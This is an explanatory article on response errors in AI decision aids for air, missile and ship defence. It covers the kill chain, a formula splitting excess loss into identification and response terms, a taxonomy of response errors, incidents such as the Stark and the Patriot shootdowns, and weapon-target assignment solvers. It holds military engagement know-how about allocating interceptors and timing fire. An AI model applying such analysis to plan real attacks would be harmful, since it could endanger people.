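# Response errors in AI decision aids for threat management

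## What must a defensive system decide after it has detected a threat?

A decision aid is software that assesses a military situation and recommends what to do. Armed forces use these aids in air, missile and ship defence, where a crew may have only seconds or minutes to deal with an attack. A decision aid that helps direct forces in combat is called a battle management aid. It produces a course of action (COA), a proposed plan that states which forces or weapons do what, against what, and when.

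These aids can make two kinds of error. An identification error is a mistake about what is there, such as missing a missile, reporting one that does not exist or getting its type wrong. An aid makes a response error when it identifies everything correctly but recommends a poor response, such as firing too late or using five interceptors where two would have been enough. The difference is easiest to see by following a single missile from the first radar echo to the last shot.

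### One missile, step by step

Military writers call this sequence the kill chain, because a break at any link stops the weapon from having its effect. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues, March 2023) divides the naval version into 28 functions, 13 of which come after the crew has confirmed that the threat is real. Attackers and defenders follow much the same chain, but the defender is reacting to the attacker's move, so the attacker determines when the defender must start.

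In an invented case, an anti-ship missile flies towards a warship at 300 metres a second. The ship's radar picks it up 30 kilometres away, so the crew has 100 seconds before it arrives.

The first step is detection, in which the radar's software compares the strength of an echo with a threshold to decide whether it comes from a real object or from waves and electronic noise. Tracking then joins successive echoes into one moving object with a position, speed and heading. Software does nearly all of this too, though an operator may step in when two tracks cross or one drops out.

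Next the crew has to identify whether the object is a missile, an aircraft or a bird, and whether it is hostile, friendly or civilian. Software compares its speed, height and radio emissions with stored patterns, and a decision aid may suggest a type with a confidence score. An operator usually confirms it. Suppose the crew has correctly identified a hostile anti-ship missile 20 seconds after the first echo.

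The next step is threat evaluation, which means judging how dangerous each identified object is and therefore the order in which to deal with them. The order matters a great deal if, for example, six missiles are approaching and two of them are heading for a tanker that the warship is escorting. An aid can work out each missile's time to impact and likely target and rank the missiles, and the officer in charge of air defence accepts the ranking or changes it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, for which accurate models do not exist. Threat evaluation involves both kinds. Software can calculate where a missile will be in ten seconds, but it cannot reliably predict whether the enemy is holding back a second wave, which affects how many interceptors the ship should keep in reserve.

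Then the crew must choose a response. It could fire a long-range interceptor, wait and use a gun, jam the missile's seeker, launch a decoy, turn the ship, or combine several of these. It must also decide how many weapons to use and when. With many threats and many weapons, part of the choice becomes weapon-target assignment, the mathematical problem of deciding which weapon to use against which threat. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a perpetual shortage of expensive interceptors such as the Patriot, which forces operators to decide quickly when and where to use them. The aid proposes a course of action (COA), but the decision normally stays with the commander or an officer acting on the commander's authority, who must also check the plan against the rules of engagement, the orders stating when and how force may be used. The Lightning Press'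 *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a reference guide to defence against drones, also places final approval here, after the crew has allocated tracks to weapons and just before the order to fire.

Engagement is mostly mechanical. A person gives the order, and machines launch and guide the interceptor. A decision aid may still calculate the best moment to fire.

Finally, the crew checks whether the track has vanished or something is still coming. Johnson and colleagues list confirming the impact and ordering a second attack as separate functions, and both can go wrong. Firing again at falling wreckage wastes an interceptor, while stopping too early lets a damaged missile through. An aid can estimate the chance that the missile survived and recommend firing again or stopping, but the officer who approved the first shot normally decides on the next.

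Even when the crew identifies a missile correctly, a slow recommendation can make the missile much more likely to get through. Suppose the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, the crew needs ten seconds to judge each result, and the weapon cannot hit anything closer than five kilometres. If the first interceptor leaves at second 20, the missile is 24 kilometres away and the ship has time for three attempts, at about 18, 11 and 6 kilometres. If the recommendation takes until second 70, the missile is 9 kilometres away and the ship has time for only one. Suppose also that each interceptor has a kill probability (the chance that one weapon stops one threat under stated conditions) of 0.7, and that the shots are independent. The missile then has a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of getting through three attempts and a 30% chance of getting through one.

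### Hits, misses and what follows a hit

Engineers usually score detection and identification with a table of four cells:

| | The system reports a threat | The system reports no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A threat is there** | Hit | Miss |
| **No threat is there** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that the system reports, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports as threats. Lowering the threshold for raising an alarm increases both rates, so designers have to accept more false alarms to get more hits. If the system must also identify the type of threat, the table of actual against reported threats needs a row and a column for each type, and every entry off the diagonal is an identification error.

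Both kinds of mistake have killed people. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* committed what the table calls a false alarm when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed 290 people. AI played little or no part. Later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). A miss occurred in January 2024 at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, when an attack drone arrived while a friendly drone was returning (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). Nobody fired an interceptor, and three soldiers died.

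The table does not record how the defenders responded to a hit. If a system faces 100 real missiles in a trial and reports 95 of them, its hit rate is 95%, whether the crew then stopped all 95 or fired too late at half of them.

Gopalaswamy and Dant give two cases that fall into this gap. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and no one had the authority to act. In the Red Sea, US warships shot down hundreds of drones launched by Yemen's Houthi movement, using interceptors that cost a hundred times more than their targets. The Red Sea case looks like a success in a table of hits and misses. Whether it also includes response errors depends on whether the ships had a cheaper weapon that would have worked in time, which cannot be determined from the price ratio.

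Buyers of defence software can also overlook the choice of response. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for AI that takes at most five seconds, and preferably two, to fuse sensor data into warnings of missile and space threats. According to Peck, bidders had to show better speed and accuracy in detecting events, characterising them and attributing them to a source. It is reasonable to judge a warning tool only on how well it identifies threats, but the unit also wanted the output to drive automated command and control, which requires choosing a response as well.

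### Where recommendation fits, and who acts on it

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished four stages of work that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the missile example, radar detection is part of acquiring information, while tracking, identification and threat evaluation are part of analysing it. Recommending a COA is part of selecting a decision, and launching the interceptor is part of carrying it out.

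The scheme is useful here because automating different stages leaves people with different jobs. An officer who receives an automated picture of the battle still has to make a plan, while one who receives an automated plan has to judge it, often in less time than it would take to make another.

Software that helps with this third stage is old. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision support systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on hand-built decision trees, and follow them through machine learning to language models. Current aids use three kinds of engine:

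- An optimiser searches the possible assignments of weapons to threats for the one with the best calculated result.
- A learned policy is a trained model, usually a neural network, that goes straight from a description of the situation to an action, after practice on many simulated battles.
- A language model, the technology behind chatbots, reads a description of the situation and writes a COA in words.

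Each has its own ways of producing a bad plan, which depend on how it calculates.

An aid that recommends also differs from a system that acts unless someone stops it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers the latter as operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems. Once a person has switched it on, such a system can select and engage targets without further input, although an operator can override it, according to the definition reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject gives the common shorthand, "human on the loop", and notes that the directive's categories are based on the operator's role and have little to do with how advanced the technology is.

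The two arrangements can run on identical calculations, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If an operator is distracted or unsure and does not respond, a recommending aid fires no weapon and a supervised system fires one. A bad recommendation to shoot therefore takes effect in the first arrangement only if someone approves it, and in the second if nobody stops it in time. The reverse applies to a bad recommendation to hold fire, because under supervision somebody has to notice that the system is not firing. Armed forces have most reason to accept supervised action in missile defence. The 2012 text of the Department of Defense directive already allowed it for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

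Public debate often blurs these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued in July 2026. The official definitions are also changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that.

### Decision aids in 2026

By late 2026 AI decision aids were in daily military use, most visibly for attack. The main American platform is the Maven Smart System, command and intelligence software that runs on Palantir technology. It had more than 100,000 users in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through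 Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

The Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a court filing that a second language model, xAI's Grok, helped US forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) explains that the government wanted the court to dismiss a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres. The official therefore had reason to stress how useful the model was, and "helped" could cover anything from summarising reports to choosing aim points. Claude is no longer on the platform, after Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over limits on its use. A Pentagon official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads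 off Anthropic by October*, that all Maven work had moved to other models by September, and users were working with ChatGPT and Grok.

These aids pick targets for attack, so what happened in Iran is weak evidence about aids that answer an incoming threat. US doctrine keeps the two tasks apart. The Federation of American Scientists' *Countering Air and Missile Threats* summarises the 2007 edition of that doctrine, in which offensive operations destroy aircraft and missiles before the enemy can use them and defensive operations intercept them in use. An attacker can usually postpone a strike to check the intelligence again, but a ship with a missile 100 seconds away has no time to do so. The measure of success also differs. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. A defensive aid,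 by contrast, has to protect something with a limited stock of weapons.

Their best-known failures may also differ. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released its findings. O'Connor cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. If outdated intelligence was to blame, the disaster began with a mistake about what the building was, which is an identification error.

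The public record on defensive systems is thinner, and much of it covers the early stages of the chain. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command told the Senate in May that an AI tool was passing intelligence about Iranian threats to aircrews in two to three seconds, a task that had taken people 20 to 30 minutes. The general said the tool had saved many aircraft (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). But the tool only provides information, and the crews decide how to respond.

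The programme manager of Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield with interceptors in orbit, has said that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and shift towards automation as a threat accelerates. The same system would therefore switch between recommending actions and taking them. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who work in the defence industry and support the programme, object that nobody has settled who makes that shift or which engagements the machine should then refuse. They searched the contracts awarded so far and found neither the rule that connects sensor to shooter nor a test that proves it. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the programme's first large tests were meant to validate command and control and the links from sensors to weapons, but a working link can still carry an order to fire at the wrong moment.

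## When is the response at fault and not the identification?

A poor recommendation counts as a response error only if a better one was available, given a correct identification of the threats and the information then at hand. An evaluator can test for this by correcting any mistake about what the threats are and running the aid again. If the aid now recommends the best available response, the identification was at fault; otherwise, the aid has made a response error.

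Whether the response or the identification is at fault determines what needs repair. If an aid labels a missile correctly and then picks the wrong weapon against it, a better radar will not help. Published lists of AI failures do not always separate the two kinds of error. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists faulty or poor recommendations separately from biased, skewed or uncertain predictions. But *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) includes a scheme, taken from a student project, that sorts failures by source, such as broken equipment, AI programming or enemy attack. One of its two examples of a programming failure is labelling a hostile threat as non-hostile, which is an identification error. The other is being unable to process several threats at once, which could spoil the response even if every label were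 right.

### What was known and what was possible

Suppose a ship has time for one shot at a missile heading for an asset worth 100 points. Interceptor A has a kill probability of 0.4, interceptor B has a kill probability of 0.8, and they cost the same. The expected loss is the chance that the missile survives multiplied by the asset's value, so it is 60 points for A and 20 for B. The aid should recommend B, and a miss would be bad luck. Recommending A would be an error even if A hit, because over ten such attacks A would save the asset about four times and B about eight.

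An investigator who knows how an engagement ended therefore has to set that knowledge aside. When correcting the identification, the investigator may give the aid the true identity of each object, but not whether the interceptor will hit or whether the enemy is holding back a second wave, since nobody knew that at the time. A recommendation to use the best interceptors on the first wave is an error if the intelligence available then pointed to a second wave, but sound if the second wave came as a complete surprise.

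The alternative also has to be feasible. The weapon must be loaded, working, in range and allowed by the rules of engagement, and someone must be able to find the plan in time. An hour-long computer search may find a better plan than the aid's, but a ship with 100 seconds to respond could not have used it.

### Splitting the loss in two

Excess loss is the expected loss from the recommended response minus the expected loss from the best available one. A short formula divides it between identification and response, using these symbols:

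- s is the true situation, and s′ is the situation as the aid has assessed it.
- r is the aid's rule for turning an assessment into a recommendation. So r(s′) is what the aid actually recommends, and r(s) is what it would recommend after a correct identification.
- a∗ is the best response available in the true situation.
- L(a, s) is the expected loss from response a when the situation is s.

Total excess loss = [L(r(s′), s) − L(r(s), s)] + [L(r(s), s) − L(a∗, s)]

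The formula adds and subtracts the same quantity, L(r(s), s), so the total is unchanged. The first pair of brackets contains the identification term, which is the extra loss from misidentifying the situation. The second pair contains the response term, which is the extra loss that remains when the identification is correct.

In the example, suppose the aid identifies the missile correctly and recommends A. The identification term is 60 − 60 = 0 and the response term is 60 − 20 = 40, so the whole excess loss is response error.

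Now suppose the aid mistakes the missile for a slow drone, and its rule for slow drones happens to pick B. The ship fires B, the best interceptor it has. The identification term is 20 − 60 = −40 and the response term is still 60 − 20 = 40, so the two errors cancel. Testers who recorded only the choice of weapon, or reported only the total, would see no sign of either error. But if engineers then improved the aid's classifier, the aid would identify the missile correctly, recommend A and raise the expected loss from 20 to 60.

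The errors can also add up. If the aid mistakes the missile for an aircraft and picks a third interceptor with a kill probability of only 0.1 against the missile, the expected loss is 90. The identification term is 30 and the response term is 40, for a total of 70.

The result depends on which correction comes first. An analyst could instead correct the rule first, replacing the aid's rule with a perfect one while keeping the wrong picture. Suppose A is the best weapon against slow drones. In the lucky case, a perfect rule working from the wrong picture would pick A, with a loss of 60. The response term would be 20 − 60 = −40 and the identification term 60 − 20 = 40, the reverse of the earlier result.

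Either order is valid, but correcting the identification first has practical advantages. A tester can do it by giving the aid the true identity of every threat, which is called a fixed-identification test. The response term also cannot be negative, because no available response is better than the best one, so a bad rule gets no credit when a mistake happens to produce a good response.

The best response, a∗, is the hardest quantity to find, and with dozens of threats and weapons it may be impractical to calculate. A tester can still prove an error by finding any available alternative with a lower expected loss than the chosen response. The response term is at least as large as the difference between the two expected losses.

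### Types of response error

The table sorts response errors by what is wrong with the plan. In every example, the aid has identified the threats correctly.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Infeasible | The aid recommends a missile against a drone that is already too close for the missile to hit. |
| Ineffective | The aid picks an interceptor with a kill probability of 0.4 when one with 0.8 is ready. |
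| Wrongly prioritised | The aid sends the first shot at the nearest drone, which is unarmed, while an armed one closes in behind it. |
| Late or out of date | The plan arrives after the last moment to fire, or relies on positions that are 30 seconds old. |
| Disproportionate or against the rules of engagement | The aid recommends bombing a launch site when the orders allow only shooting down the missile. |
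| Wasteful of stock | The aid recommends five interceptors where two would have been enough. |
| In conflict with another aid | Aids on two ships pick the same missile and leave a second one alone. |
| Wrong about firing again or stopping | The aid recommends another shot at falling wreckage, or stops while a damaged missile is still flying. |

A single plan can belong to several types. A late plan, for instance, is often infeasible by the time it arrives.

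Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes how, in June 2025, one drone came inside the minimum range of the missiles on the USS *Thomas Hudner*, and the crew engaged it with the ship's five-inch gun. An aid that recommended a missile at that point would have identified the target correctly but proposed an infeasible response. Even if the crew had rejected the recommendation at once, they would have lost seconds they needed to fire the gun.

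In a 2021 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, which Johnson summarises, Daniel Edwards simulated battles between a ship with a laser weapon and swarms of drones. When the ship shot at the closest drone first, it won 106 of 161 battles, or 66%. When it shot at the armed drone first, it won 100 of 112, or 89%. The gap is too large to be chance, though differences between the two sets of battles could explain some of it. Shooting at the closest drone is a response error only if it was possible to tell which drone was armed. Otherwise, the closest drone may be the best guess.

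Ineffective plans can come from a bad forecast of how a battle will go. Edwards also trained three kinds of model to predict whether the ship would win. A decision tree was right in 33 of 34 battles in which the ship shot at the armed drone first, but a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, was right in only 27. Since the ship won 89% of all such battles, predicting a win every time would probably have done better than the regression. In three of its seven mistakes, the regression predicted a win but the ship lost. An aid that relied on those forecasts could have recommended a losing plan even if every drone had been labelled correctly.

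Late plans and stale plans need different remedies. A late plan was good when the aid calculated it, but it arrives after the chance to use it has gone, so the aid needs to calculate faster. A stale plan arrives in time but fits an earlier situation, so the aid needs fresher data. For example, an anti-ship missile at 300 metres a second covers nine kilometres in 30 seconds, so a plan based on data that old would use a position about nine kilometres behind the missile.

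The loss must include the value of the interceptors to show waste. Suppose each shot has a kill probability of 0.8, the asset is again worth 100 points, and the crew fires all its shots before seeing any results. If only damage counts, every extra shot lowers the expected loss, from 20 with one shot to 4 with two and about 0.03 with five. If each interceptor is worth 5 points, the totals become 25 with one, 14 with two, 15.8 with three and about 25 with five. Two shots are now best, and firing five adds about 11 points of excess loss. A commander who expects more attacks before the next delivery should assign each interceptor a higher value, so whether a given salvo is wasteful can change from week to week.

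The rules of engagement are harder to fit into a sum of this kind. If the loss counts only damage to the ship, bombing a forbidden launch site might score better than any permitted response. Even with a penalty for breaking the rules, an aid will still recommend the strike whenever enough is at stake. A safer design excludes forbidden plans before comparing the rest. Disproportionate responses are harder to exclude in advance, because a permitted response can still do more harm than the threat justifies. The loss therefore has to include harm to civilians and the risk of a wider war.

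Two recommendations can each look sensible but be wrong together. Suppose two missiles each threaten a different asset worth 100 points, and two ships each have one shot with a kill probability of 0.8. If the ships split the targets, the expected loss is 20 + 20 = 40. If both fire at the same missile, it is 4 + 100 = 104. Neither crew could see the mistake from its own screen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air defence system's record in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and found conditions that could lead to such conflicts. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and batteries, radar aircraft and warships lacked the links to match and share their tracks.

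### Borderline cases

Some mistakes are hard to classify as identification or response errors. The simplest example is a wrong subtype, as when an aid mistakes one model of anti-ship missile for another. If the same interceptor is best against both, the mistake causes no loss and the identification term is zero. But if one model homes in on radar echoes and the other on heat, the aid may recommend chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, against a heat-seeking missile. Correcting the subtype would correct the recommendation, so the loss comes from identification. Test labels therefore need to be detailed enough to distinguish threats that require different responses.

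An error is harder to classify when the aid gives the right label with the wrong confidence. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence that an object is a missile, but the aid reports 60% and recommends firing only above 80%. The ship does not fire, even though a table of hits and misses may record the identification as a hit. This is also an identification error, because the aid would have recommended firing if its confidence had been right.

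Now suppose the evidence supports only a 60% probability that the object is a missile, and that it is otherwise a drifting balloon. Holding fire has an expected loss of 60. Firing interceptor B, which adds 5 points to the loss whatever the object is, has an expected loss of 17 (0.6 × 20 + 5). The rule is too cautious, so this is a response error. Telling the aid that the object is a missile would hide the fault, because the aid would then fire. A fixed-identification test can therefore miss response errors that arise only under uncertainty. To catch this one, a tester has to give the aid the 60% probability and compare its recommendation with the best choice for someone who knows no more than that.

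The best choice at 60% also depends on what else the object might be. If the alternative is an airliner, and shooting it down counts as a loss of 1,000 points, firing has an expected loss of 337 points, so the aid should hold fire.

An aid may correctly identify a foreign fighter aircraft but wrongly assume that it will fly past. Judging intent means forecasting human behaviour, so it belongs to threat evaluation, not identification. The aid should weigh the chance of an attack along with its other uncertainties, and it makes a response error if it weighs that chance badly given the evidence. Someone who counts "hostile" as part of an object's identity would call the same mistake an identification error, so testers have to state which convention they use.

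Assuming the most likely intent can be an error even when the assumption is usually right. Suppose a fighter has a 5% chance of attacking. An unprepared ship would lose 100 points in an attack and a prepared one would lose 30, but preparing always loses 1 point through disruption. The expected loss is 5 points without preparation and 2.5 with it, so the crew should prepare even though 19 fighters in 20 will not attack. With these figures, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack exceeds about 1.4%.

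### USS *Stark*, 1987

In the incidents that follow, crews and older automation rather than modern AI made the choices, but the same test applies.

On the evening of May 17, 1987, an Iraqi Mirage F-1 fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the US frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 of the ship's crew. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released with many passages blacked out, shows that the crew had identified the aircraft. Another US warship had repeatedly reported it over the radio as an Iraqi aircraft flying a "ship attack profile", and crew in the *Stark*'s operations room were listening. At about 9:04 p.m. the crew told headquarters that they had it on their own radar and judged it to be an Iraqi F-1.

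The officer directing the ship's defence expected the fighter to fly past and gave little weight to the possibility of an attack. At about 9:03, a sailor asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer replied, "No, wait". The fighter was then 43 nautical miles away, and the Exocet's nominal range was 38. At about 9:05 the fighter turned towards the ship, and nobody in the operations room noticed. It fired its first missile at about 9:07, and the missile hit two minutes later. The second hit within another 30 seconds. The crew armed the chaff launchers just before the first impact but fired no chaff or weapons.

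The ship also carried a Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots at missiles at close range. The U.S. Navy found that the gun was in standby throughout the attack, but the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* says the crew put it into standby at about 9:08.

The crew had good reason to prepare. Intelligence messages had warned of Iraqi attack flights in the area, and Iraqi aircraft had flown two that morning. A briefing had described a deliberate attack on a US warship as unlikely but an indiscriminate attack as a significant danger. Under the rules of engagement, the commander was responsible for protecting the ship, and US forces did not intend to absorb a first attack.

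A better response was also available. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system, if properly used, could have protected the ship from the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. How well the weapons would have worked is less certain. The Phalanx had intermittently failed a test, and the crew had not fired it to check its calibration since March. But the crew could also have warned the pilot earlier, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear field of fire and filled the vacant post at the weapons console, all with little downside.

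The case is still not a pure response error. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the crew judged that the fighter's radar was searching for targets and not guiding a weapon. If they misjudged the signal, that was an identification error. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and at first reported it as something on the surface. When the lookout later called out an inbound missile, the warning did not reach the officer directing the defence. The crew therefore responded badly to an aircraft they had identified, and then largely failed to notice the missiles it fired.

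### USS *El Paso*, 1989

On October 11, 1989, the US cargo ship *El Paso* was firing its Phalanx gun at a target drone during an exercise off the east coast. The gun hit the drone, then reportedly fired at it again as a continuing threat while it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of another US ship, the *Iwo Jima*, killing one officer and injuring another sailor. The Navy confirmed at the time that objects fired by the Phalanx had hit the two men, but the report that the gun fired at the falling drone comes from later accounts.

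If those accounts are right, the gun was tracking the correct object, and the mistake was to keep firing after it had wrecked the drone. With the *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire, shooting would have been the wrong response even to an intact target drone, which posed no danger that justified risking another ship's crew. One could still argue that the system misidentified wreckage as a working drone, and that correcting that label might have stopped the gun.

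### *Vincennes*, Patriot and later mistakes

According to the US Navy, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter in 1988. They would not have fired if they had known it was an airliner, so the loss counts under the identification term. The formula leaves out whether firing on a real F-14 would have been right, because no F-14 was there. The classification is less clear if the crew is judged by the level of confidence the evidence justified. If the evidence left a serious chance that the aircraft was civilian, firing may also have been a response error, as in the example of the airliner and the balloon.

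The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 also began with wrong labels. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported that Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter during the invasion of Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board found that the system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. The electronic equipment meant to recognise friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. With the right labels, the batteries would have had no reason to fire.

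But the board also criticised how the batteries turned labels into action. The operating procedure was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the software mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, there would be about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. About three missile labels in ten would then be wrong, and firing on every label would be a poor rule. The actual record was not far from this, since the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put shootdowns of friendly aircraft at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which matches two out of eleven.

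MIT Technology Review similarly argued that the high degree of automation allowed identification errors to become fatal. The psychologist John Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, described its semi-automatic and automatic modes in a report for CNAS, a Washington think tank (2017). Choosing between them is a decision about the response that officers can make long before any target appears. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help even if the labels remained as unreliable. Such faults can start even earlier. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software.

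Mistaken identity still causes accidents. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and a missile fired at a second one passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In February 2026 US border agents near El Paso, Texas, used a laser to shoot down what turned out to be a party balloon, Defense One's *The D Brief* (2026) reported. Correct identification would have removed the reason to fire in both cases.

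Pure response errors appear much less often in the public record, but the record is a poor guide to how common they are. Shooting down a friendly aircraft leads to an inquiry, whereas firing three interceptors too many only uses up stock, and the result of a late shot can look like an enemy success. Outsiders also rarely have the evidence to compare a decision with its alternatives. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the section containing Sharp's opinions is blacked out in the released copy of the *Stark* investigation.

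## How does a decision aid choose a response, and how does the choice go wrong?

An aid that uses optimisation scores each possible plan, usually by expected loss, and recommends the one with the lowest score. Even if the aid identifies every threat correctly and finds the lowest score, its recommendation can be poor because the score depends on kill probabilities, values and assumptions that may be wrong. Learned policies and language models do not have to calculate such a score, but similar mistakes can enter through their training data and prompts.

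### Weapon-target assignment

The usual starting point is the weapon-target assignment problem. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, state it as choosing the assignments that minimise this sum:

Σ_j V_j × Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij

- j numbers the threats and i numbers the weapons.
- V_j is the value of threat j, here the loss if it gets through.
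- p_ij is the kill probability of weapon i against threat j, so 1 − p_ij is the chance that the threat survives that weapon.
- x_ij is 1 if the plan fires weapon i at threat j and 0 if it does not. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so a weapon that the plan does not fire at a threat has no effect on it.
- Π_i multiplies these chances over all the weapons, which gives the chance that threat j survives everything fired at it. Σ_j adds up the expected losses from all the threats.

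The plan can use each weapon at most once, so for any weapon i, the values of x_ij across all the threats add up to 0 or 1.

Each extra shot at the same threat saves less on average than the one before. If a threat is worth 100 points and each interceptor has a kill probability of 0.7, the first saves an average of 70 points, the second 21 and the third about 6.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the interceptors fail independently. If a single shared fault caused every failure, the interceptors would all miss together, and the expected loss would stay at 30 points however many the ship fired.

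### Why large cases are hard

With ten weapons and ten threats, each weapon has 11 options, because it can be assigned to any one of the threats or held back. That makes 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible plans. A computer that scored a billion plans a second would take 26 seconds to check them all. With 20 weapons and 20 threats, it would take almost nine billion years.

The problem is much easier if each threat gets exactly one weapon. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes the Hungarian algorithm, a 1950s method that finds the best one-to-one matching in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the problem's size. It works because the value of each pairing does not depend on the others. In the full problem, several weapons can share a threat, so the value of one shot depends on the other shots at the same target.

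*How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that the full problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time. The paper also shows that if the number of threats is fixed, a program can get as close as desired to the best plan in a reasonable time.

Many large cases are nevertheless quick to solve. According to Pytlak and colleagues, directly solving a problem with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes. Their fastest solver, which builds on work by Bertsimas and Paskov, took about a tenth of a second on a desktop computer. It treats each set of weapons that the defender could fire at one target as a single option. The expected loss from each set is a fixed number, which removes the awkward product from the formula. Two hundred weapons allow about 10^60 sets for each target,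 so the solver starts with a few and adds only those that could lower the total expected loss.

With 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets, the solver took about three minutes. Having more weapons than targets can slow it down a great deal. With 5,000 targets, it took 22 seconds for 5,000 weapons but almost 20 minutes for 7,500. One of its shortcuts rounds fractional answers, so the resulting plan is not guaranteed to be the best but is typically very close.

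Many programs use simpler rules, called heuristics, which give a fast answer but often no measure of how far it falls short of the best one. A greedy heuristic, for example, repeatedly picks the shot that saves the most at that moment. Suppose two threats are worth 100 points each. Interceptor 1 has a kill probability of 0.8 against the first threat and 0.75 against the second, while interceptor 2 has 0.7 against the first and 0.1 against the second. The greedy rule sends interceptor 1 at the first threat, saving an expected 80 points. Interceptor 2 would then save another 14 points against the first threat or 10 against the second, so the rule sends it at the first too. The expected loss is 106 points. Sending interceptor 1 at the second threat and interceptor 2 at the first would reduce it to 55.

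Some heuristics come with a guarantee. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a defender who fires a fixed number of shots in each round and sees the results before the next. Spreading the shots evenly over the surviving threats is optimal when all the threats are equally hard to stop. When they differ, this rule needs at most a fixed number of extra rounds on average, however many threats there are, as long as the number of shots per round grows at least as fast as the number of threats. But even one extra round may be too many for a ship that has time for only three.

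For a ship facing a few dozen threats, a modern solver can usually find the best plan, or one very close to it, in time. A bad recommendation is therefore more likely to come from what goes into the calculation than from the solver.

### Wrong probabilities, values and objectives

Suppose two interceptors face two threats worth 100 and 60 points. Each interceptor has a 0.7 chance of stopping either threat, except that interceptor 2 has only a 0.1 chance of stopping the 60-point threat. The aid's data incorrectly lists that chance as 0.75.

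| Plan | Expected loss on the aid's data | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor 1 at the first threat, 2 at the second | 30 + 15 = 45 | 30 + 54 = 84 |
| Interceptor 2 at the first threat, 1 at the second | 30 + 18 = 48 | 30 + 18 = 48 |

The aid recommends the first plan and calculates its expected loss as 45 points. The true expected loss is 84, and swapping the interceptors would have reduced it to 48. The aid identified both threats correctly and its solver found the lowest score, so neither a better radar nor a better solver would have helped.

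The recommendation counts as a response error only if someone already knew about interceptor 2's weakness, for example from trial results that nobody had entered into the aid's data.

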